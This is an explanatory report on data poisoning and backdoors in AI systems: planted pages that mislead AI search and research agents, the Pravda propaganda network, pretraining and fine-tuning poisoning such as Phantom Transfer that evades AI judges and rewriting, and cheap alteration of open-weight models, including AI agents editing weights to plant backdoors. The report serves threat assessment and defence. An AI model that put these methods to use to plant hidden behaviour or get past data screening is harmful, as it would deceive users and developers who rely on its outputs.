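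After r/biohackers changed its rules, the team ran another test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements. For 46 of them (10%), Co-STORM's reports recommended a compound that does not exist. The rate was lower than before because the questions were more varied and the altered page turned up less often, but some people would presumably act on such advice.

The team only counted citations from commercial products, because attacking them would have meant putting false content on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three citations) of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The phrase "trivially easy" in 404 Media's headline therefore goes further than the evidence, particularly for ChatGPT.

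An agent could ignore sites where users write the content. When the researchers made Co-STORM do this, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score, which another AI model assigned, misses much of what first-hand accounts contribute. Filters that look for unnatural text did worse than no filter, because the planted recommendations were more fluent than real Reddit posts. Such a filter would have kept the planted text and removed the real posts.

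### A propaganda network with millions of articles

A seller or a journalist works with a handful of pages, but the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. The network's roughly 150 websites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them, and The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

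Because the network's audience is so small, researchers suspect that it writes for machines. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had published, the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

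Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had worded some to get around safety filters, and had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each one four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

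All 34 citations came from narrow questions. Questions that used NewsGuard's wording produced 14 of them, and questions that closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20. Questions about famous, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search returns whatever else exists. They argue that if the network had influenced the models in general, its sites would have appeared in answers to questions of every kind.

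Later studies used different questions and found very different rates. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on work by the British think tank Demos, which examined claims from another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, asked only about data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026), describes a system that automatically writes questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

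| Study | Questions about | Systems | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Famous and obscure Kremlin claims | 4 | 5% of 416 |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 | About one in six of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 2 | 70–71% of 128 per system |
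| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes, from a set of 6,000 questions | 5 | Under 10% (nearly 90,000 answers in all) |

The 70% figure is consistent with the last row because GDI chose subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered, and it also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning attached. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or about a third of all its answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine in the December study. A user is therefore unlikely to get propaganda in response to an ordinary question, but may well get it when asking about an obscure rumour.

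A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers said yes, some repeated the claim with or without a caveat, and others said there was no evidence. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore weak evidence of how often it does so.

The title of the 2025 academic study attributes the problem to "information gaps, not manipulation", but manipulators can exploit those gaps. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes both accidental failures and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI answers. Journalists cannot fill every gap in advance. Reputable outlets had not reported the capture of Volnoye, for example, because it had not happened. Anyone who invents an event creates a subject that nobody else has covered, as Germain did with the hot-dog championship.

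A large budget may therefore buy less influence over AI answers than one might expect. Millions of articles have not made chatbots repeat the network's claims often on well-covered subjects, while a single page can be enough on a subject that little else has been written about. But money lets the network cover thousands of obscure subjects at once, in many languages.

### Two routes with different uses

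None of these studies shows that Pravda articles changed a model's parameters. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' normal websites, which are connected to search, and NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". When an answer cites a Pravda page, the chatbot most likely found the page through search while answering.

The difference determines how fast an attack works and who can stop it.

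| | Planted page or post | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Under a day for the hot-dog page | Months, often more than a year |
| How long it lasts | As long as the page stays online and ranks well | The life of the model, unless later training weakens it |
| Systems affected | Any that retrieve the page, including newer models | Only models trained on the data |
| What a user can see | Often a link to the source | No source |
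| How to correct it | Delete, block or outrank the page | Filter the answers or retrain the model |

A planted page can outlast the model that first repeated it, because the next model may use the same search results. It can also affect several products at once. In the Cornell study, STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 frequently retrieved user-written pages, so a comment on one of those pages could have reached both.

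Links to sources make planted pages easier to detect, but AI answers don't always include them. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Many people don't follow links anyway. Germain told Scientific American that since AI Overviews appeared, Google has sent as much as 70% less traffic to other sites for certain kinds of search. In an ordinary list of results, readers would have seen that the claim about Germain came from Germain's own website.

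Planting text for AI search to retrieve suits someone who wants a quick result on a narrow subject. A supplement seller who wants customers this month may get some from one comment on the right page. By the earlier estimate, getting 250 comments into a training set could mean posting more than 6,000, and the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. Planted text also suits false reports about events too recent to be in any existing model's training data.

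Poisoned training data is more useful than planted pages for giving an AI system hidden behaviour. A planted page can make an agent respond secretly to a company's file paths only if the agent happens to read that page while working. Poisoned training data can also affect systems that never search the web.

Pages that propagandists write for today's search engines may also end up in AI training data, since they are still online when the next crawler comes. If all 3.6 million of the Pravda network's articles from 2024 had entered Olmo 3's final training mix, they would have made up about 0.1% of its web documents. The real figure is probably much lower, because many of the articles are translations of the same texts and filters would have removed a large share. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia editors were citing the network's sites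 as sources, which gives its claims another route into training data. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* blocked propaganda sites, including the network's.

### Changes to AI search

On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to state that they cover AI answers. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and a site that breaks the policies can lose its place in the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update clarified existing rules and added no new ones. That month, Google (2026) also published a guide for site owners that disputes common claims about GEO and recommends the same good practice as for ordinary search.

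Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. InternetUA reports that OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying that ChatGPT cites its sources openly and filters harmful content, and that the company is trying to detect covert influence campaigns. In these statements, neither company said how many planted pages still get through.

The courts may push the companies further. In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Germain suggests the law may not protect AI answers, because the company's own product writes them. According to 404 Media, a German court has already ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.

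Blocking known propaganda sites had mixed results in a small trial by GDI. With a list of 191 sites excluded, Claude's answers matched a listed site in 1 case out of 34, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, perhaps because other sites had repeated it. A blocklist would not have stopped Germain either, because his website had no history of spreading falsehoods.

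Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect data voids and warn the chatbot. Some already warn human users, though inconsistently. Even without such a warning, one of Claude's answers about Volnoye included the caveat that every report Claude had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation.

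## How security researchers weigh cheap attacks

Many people could afford to try a cheap attack, but they may have no reason to, or may have an easier way to get what they want. Security researchers consider this when they decide how seriously to take the attack. For example, a supplement seller would probably write a Reddit comment for AI search to find rather than tamper with training data.

### Price, likelihood and impact

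A threat assessment usually ranks attacks by likelihood and by impact, meaning the harm a successful attack would do. The attacker's cost is one part of likelihood. A simple way to see how it matters is to calculate what an attacker can expect to gain:

expected gain = *s* × *V* − *C*

Here *s* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost. Suppose a criminal wants to run code on a software company's computers and values success at $50,000. All the figures in the table are invented.

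| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen developer account | $1,000 | 10% | $4,000 |
| Poisoned training data | $5,000 | 1% | −$4,500 |
| Poisoned training data, after a cheaper method appears | $100 | 1% | $400 |

The cheaper method turns poisoning from a loss into a small profit, so the company should now treat it as possible. The company should still expect the criminal to steal an account, which pays ten times as much. But if it protects its accounts well enough that theft succeeds only 2% of the time, the expected profit from theft falls to zero and poisoning becomes the better choice for the criminal.

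Attackers have already used such a shortcut against people who use AI coding tools. The security company StepSecurity reported that in June 2026 someone used a contributor's account to add files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The files ran the attacker's code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. Hours later, GitHub, which hosts the code, disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. The attacker got the kind of access that a backdoor in an agent is meant to provide, without influencing a model or waiting for anyone to train one.

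This calculation fits a criminal better than it fits a volunteer who sees poisoning as a protest, or a state that would wait years for a hidden backdoor in a rival's systems. Researchers therefore have to consider each type of attacker separately, as well as the number of attackers. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The real chance could be far lower because the attempts may not be independent; for example, one filter might stop them all.

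An unlikely attack can be worth defending against if it would do enough harm, and a backdoor in a popular model could affect all its users at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an attacker can produce more malicious content for almost nothing, while defenders keep paying for tools, monitoring and training.

Researchers also need a way to keep a laboratory result apart from a real incident. Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks from A to D:

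- Level A is a controlled experiment.
- Level B is worrying behaviour in a real system or released model, without proof of malicious intent.
- Level C is a confirmed malicious product or real compromise.
- Level D is a hypothesis.

The grade applies to one step of an attack, so a chain of Level A steps remains a scenario until someone observes the whole chain. By this standard, the pretraining backdoors planted with 250 documents and those in command-line agents are both Level A. That is good evidence that such backdoors are possible, but little evidence of how often anyone will attempt them.

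### What the official frameworks ask for

Four widely used documents cover the poisoning of web data. They serve different purposes, and none estimates how likely a small group is to succeed.

In the US standards institute's 2025 catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues give researchers and developers a common vocabulary. They classify attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the labels, the model or its source code, and by what they know. They class web-data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, one that reaches a product through something its maker obtained from outside. They suggest defences such as checking downloaded files against published hashes, cleaning the data and inspecting the trained model, but warn that existing defences have limits. Following the catalogue is voluntary.

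*AI Data Security* (May 2025) is practical guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, published with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies assume that an outsider may be able to alter web data, and they describe how attackers can buy expired domains or time their Wikipedia edits. They ask developers to record where data came from, verify hashes and use digital signatures. They also suggest that buyers ask model providers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. However, a provider could honestly certify a model with a new backdoor if nobody had yet discovered the poisoned data.

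MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI. ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models. It recommends cleaning data, tracking its origin and limiting who can change it. It grades each technique by whether it has appeared only in research, in a demonstration or in a real attack. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry *Publish Poisoned Models* gives that technique the highest grade, "realized". The entry classes the technique as resource development, meaning preparation, because a victim still has to install the model.

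The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments and leaves the choice of rules to them. A November 2025 update cited the 250-document result, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider the report authoritative on risks but limited in its coverage of technical defences.

| Framework | Assumed access to training data | Main request to developers |
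|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Any level, which the user of the catalogue must specify | Choose from a range of data and model defences |
| *AI Data Security* | Outsiders who can change web sources, as well as insiders | Track, verify and sign data |
| MITRE ATLAS | Whatever each technique requires | Clean data, track its origin and restrict access |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Varies with the studies it summarises | None, because it advises governments |

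The joint guidance is the most useful of these for someone who downloads a dataset today. Its hash checks catch a picture that was replaced by someone who bought an expired domain, but they miss a malicious comment that was already on a page when the crawler arrived, because the hash would match the poisoned page.

### The case that researchers imagine the wrong attacker

Some security researchers think their field assumes attackers have more power than real ones do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued this in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change an input so that a model makes a chosen error, but calculating the gradient usually requires detailed access to the model. The attackers in the paper's real-world cases used much simpler tricks. For example, people who made fake login pages got past an AI detector by blurring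 or cropping a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely what an attacker must have and what the attack would cost.

Surveys of people who build AI systems support part of this criticism. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied kinds of attack with the practices of 271 practitioners. They found that every kind could apply to some real system, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that outsiders rarely have. Grosse and colleagues had earlier surveyed 139 practitioners because hardly anyone knew how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory.

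This criticism fits some poisoning studies better than others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* assumes an attacker who can fill 0.1% of a pretraining set with chosen text, which is far more access than most people could obtain. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can only post comments, as any reader can. Buying a lapsed domain or editing Wikipedia also requires no knowledge of gradients, so these are the simple tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers prefer.

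The public record gives the sceptics more support. One of ATLAS's case studies is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users taught it to post abuse in 2016 by talking to it, so they did not have to get anything through a crawl or a filter. In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), the security company Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open-source model. Carlini and colleagues looked for earlier abuse of expired domains in two image datasets and found nothing malicious.

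### What a lack of incidents can prove

The usual reply is that attackers design backdoors to stay hidden, so a shortage of reports proves little. How little depends on the chance that people would notice an attack. Let π be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has successfully poisoned a major model, and let *d* be the probability that such an attack would have become public by now. If there has been no report, the probability falls to:

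π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*)

Suppose π is 10%. A lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 1% if the public would notice the attack nine times in ten, but only to about 9% if the public would notice it one time in ten.

The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against attacks that would make a popular model visibly worse for everyone, but weak evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger. An expert quoted by Nolan describes a case in between, in which a model becomes less helpful to people who speak a certain language or show certain interests. The expert says it is fairly easy to notice that a model has stopped responding, but harder to notice that it is only "handicapped". Most users would have no better version to compare it with.

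This reply can't show that hidden backdoors exist. An estimate depends more on π when records could reveal less, and the sceptics have good reasons to keep π low for attackers who lack access. A backdoor is also easier to find once someone uses it. If an agent downloads a script from a strange address, the command may appear in a log and investigators may trace it. Repeated use at many companies would probably leave evidence even if the original poisoned documents had disappeared. An attacker who saves the backdoor for a single important target could stay hidden much longer.

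### Whether the defender has the advantage

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to act first. In a single training run, this helps the developer, who can keep a copy of the data, apply a detection method that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison, and delay the model's release if something looks wrong.

The developer's advantage is smaller over several training runs. The makers of open models publish their filters, so an attacker can learn how last year's worked and write new text for the next crawl. A better detection method may also appear only after the developer has released a model.

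Inspecting this much data is also expensive. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, or about 4.4 trillion tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues put the price of a small AI model from a leading company at under $1 per million tokens. At $1 per million, using one to read every web document would cost $4.4 million, more than the $2.75 million it cost to train the largest Olmo 3 model.

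A cheaper first filter could reduce the work. If it wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, it would leave about 3.15 million to check. A person spending a minute on each would need about 26 years of full-time work, but the AI model could read them all for around $4,400. Most developers can afford this two-stage screening, but it protects them only if the first filter catches the poison and the AI model recognises it. A 2026 study shows how both can fail.

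### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data with text that almost never mentioned the subject of the attack. They gave an AI model a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and asked it to answer ordinary questions briefly. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for that target, or in which another AI model found any trace of the sentiment. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

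The researchers fine-tuned other models, the "students", on these answers and asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. Students trained on the poisoned answers often named the target, even when the teacher and student came from different companies, while those trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never did.

The team tested 11 defences that work on the data alone, and gave some of them information that no real developer would have. In one test, they told an AI judge the target and exactly how the attack worked. In another, an AI model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the target after fine-tuning. For the comparison, the team removed a random 10% of the data.

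| Target | Random removal | Fully informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The informed judge flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. Rewriting cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call both the judge and rewriting marginal. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance. Rewriting still failed to remove the preference, although Graf and colleagues found that it nearly always destroyed a trigger made of meaningless characters. The preference probably survives because the sentiment is spread thinly across the wording of thousands of answers, with no single string or claim for a filter to find. Draganov and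 colleagues suggest something similar but have not identified the features responsible.

The same defences did well against cruder poison. The judge caught every example in a published attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. So inspecting data favours the defender when the poison is visible in individual documents, like Souly and colleagues' gibberish.

*Phantom Transfer* also does not show that an outsider could carry out this attack through the web. The attacker in the study supplies the fine-tuning data, all of which was poisoned in the main tests. Success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Someone posting comments online could not fill 40% of a pretraining set. A contractor who writes a developer's fine-tuning examples, or someone who publishes a popular fine-tuning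 dataset, might come much closer to that share of the data used in fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues' argument also relies on inspecting the finished model. In the Phantom Transfer tests, an AI judge read models' answers to direct questions. It flagged something odd in every evaluation of a model with a plain pro-Reagan bias, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the team hid the bias behind a trigger. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern.

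Other researchers are looking for signs of backdoors inside the model. Microsoft (2026) described several properties that backdoored models share and presented them as groundwork for a scanner that could check large numbers of open models. Anthropic had earlier built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to catch models it had backdoored itself. According to flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, the probes scored above 99% on a measure of how well a test separates bad cases from good ones. This shows that a backdoor can leave a clear internal sign, but the researchers knew what they had planted, so it doesn't show that the same probe would find an unknown backdoor.

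Removing a backdoor is even harder. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. Directions based on Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

### Publishing the cost of an attack

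Publishing how little an attack requires can attract attackers as well as warn defenders. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could make malicious people more likely to try poisoning. The paper apparently inspired Poison Fountain, though it probably encouraged Poison Fountain's volunteers more than it helped them, since they are not planting a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues give several reasons for publishing anyway. Other researchers had already described such attacks, and the team released no code or data that would help someone carry them out. The team had not shown that the backdoor survived realistic post-training. They also thought it would be worse if developers faced an attack they had believed impossible, and hoped the result would lead to defences that work against a small, fixed number of documents.

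Disclosure can help, as it did after the work on expired domains, when maintainers added hashes to several datasets. A pretraining backdoor has no comparable repair. Developers can't simply install an update, and filtering the next training set doesn't fix a model that people are already using. Security researchers often delay publication so that a company can fix a fault, but the delay protects less here than it does with ordinary software.

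Researchers can also publish some details of an attack and withhold others. A cost estimate helps developers decide what to spend on protection, and they usually need it more than attackers, who can find out the cost by trying the attack. Ready-made poison and working code give an attacker more direct help, and researchers differ on whether to release them. *Agentic Backdoors* and *Phantom Transfer* both have public code, which lets other researchers check the results and test defences against the attacks, but also saves an attacker some work.

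Reporting an attack's price without its conditions misleads both developers and attackers. A paper that reports the failure rate with the price gives developers a better idea of the danger and may discourage some attackers. For example, the comment study's estimate that only about one attempt in 750 would succeed makes the 250-document result look much less attractive to an attacker.

### Altering a finished model for under 100 dollars

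In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear tested an attack that avoids the web crawl by altering an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Altering the model took about an hour and cost less than $100. Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) also reports that price.

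Paxton-Fear described the work in a post on X. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, she first trained the model further to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to return to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The flaw kept appearing in new requests and unfamiliar subject areas. She also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

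SecurityLab calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may have written unsafe code in general. The article also doesn't name the model or give a success rate, which makes it hard to compare the ten examples with the hundreds of documents in the pretraining studies. Ten could well be enough for Paxton-Fear because she controlled the last stage of training. Nobody filtered her examples, and no developer trained the model on clean data afterwards.

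Other tests make the low price believable. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one researcher describes altering several models on a single graphics processor, which took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. The models added potentially malicious code every time they changed a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally in every other test. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) reports a method that needs no training. Researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in models that read images and text, and the agents did it by editing the parameters, for under $30 each.

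An attacker does not have to distribute a whole model. Many people share LoRA adapters, which are small files that modify a model the user already has. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter with a small fraction of poisoned examples, without making it worse at its normal job. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned saved copy of a model can also make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

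### Getting people to use the altered copy

Paxton-Fear's price covers changing the model but not distributing it. Her changes exist only in her own copy, so people who download the official release get the original. flyingpenguin points out that any altered model is a new file with a new hash, so a company that compares its copy's hash with the official release's will notice a substitution.

To harm other people, an attacker would have to upload the altered copy and persuade them to choose it. Taking over a trusted publisher's account would provide an audience, but that requires a separate break-in. The attacker could instead offer something the official model lacks, such as a smaller version or one without safety training. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The term means that someone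 has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. A small group could therefore find an audience this way, though most uploads presumably never become popular.

People already upload harmful files to sites that host AI models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Hiding code in a model file is usually easier than changing what the model writes, because the code can run as soon as someone loads the file. But ordinary security scanners are also much more likely to find it, since they can check code but can't predict what a set of parameters will do.

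| | Poisoned web text | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Control over training | None | Full control of the last stage |
| Main obstacle | Crawl, filters and later training | Persuading people to use the copy |
| Time before it can do harm | Months, often more than a year | Hours, once someone installs it |
| People at risk | All users of any model trained on the text | Users of that copy and of models built from it |
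| Simplest protection | Screen the data and limit what agents can do | Use the official release and check its hash |

An attacker with little money who wants to plant a backdoor in some model soon would find it easier to alter an open model than to poison web text. Altering an open model is much less useful against a company that runs its own closed model or installs only official releases. Poisoned web text could in principle put a backdoor in the official release itself, and a hash check would not catch it because the hash would match.

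Semgrep and flyingpenguin disagree about what a cautious user can do. Semgrep argues that no existing method reliably detects a backdoor, even when the parameters are public, and asks for independent auditors and records of how each model was made. flyingpenguin agrees about the records but argues that public parameters make an audit possible, because outsiders can't examine a closed model at all. A user of an official release can already use both pieces of advice by checking the file's hash and asking where the training data came from. Checking the official hash doesn't help a user of an abliterated model, one whose refusals have been removed, because removing them changes the parameters and the hash would differ with or without a backdoor.
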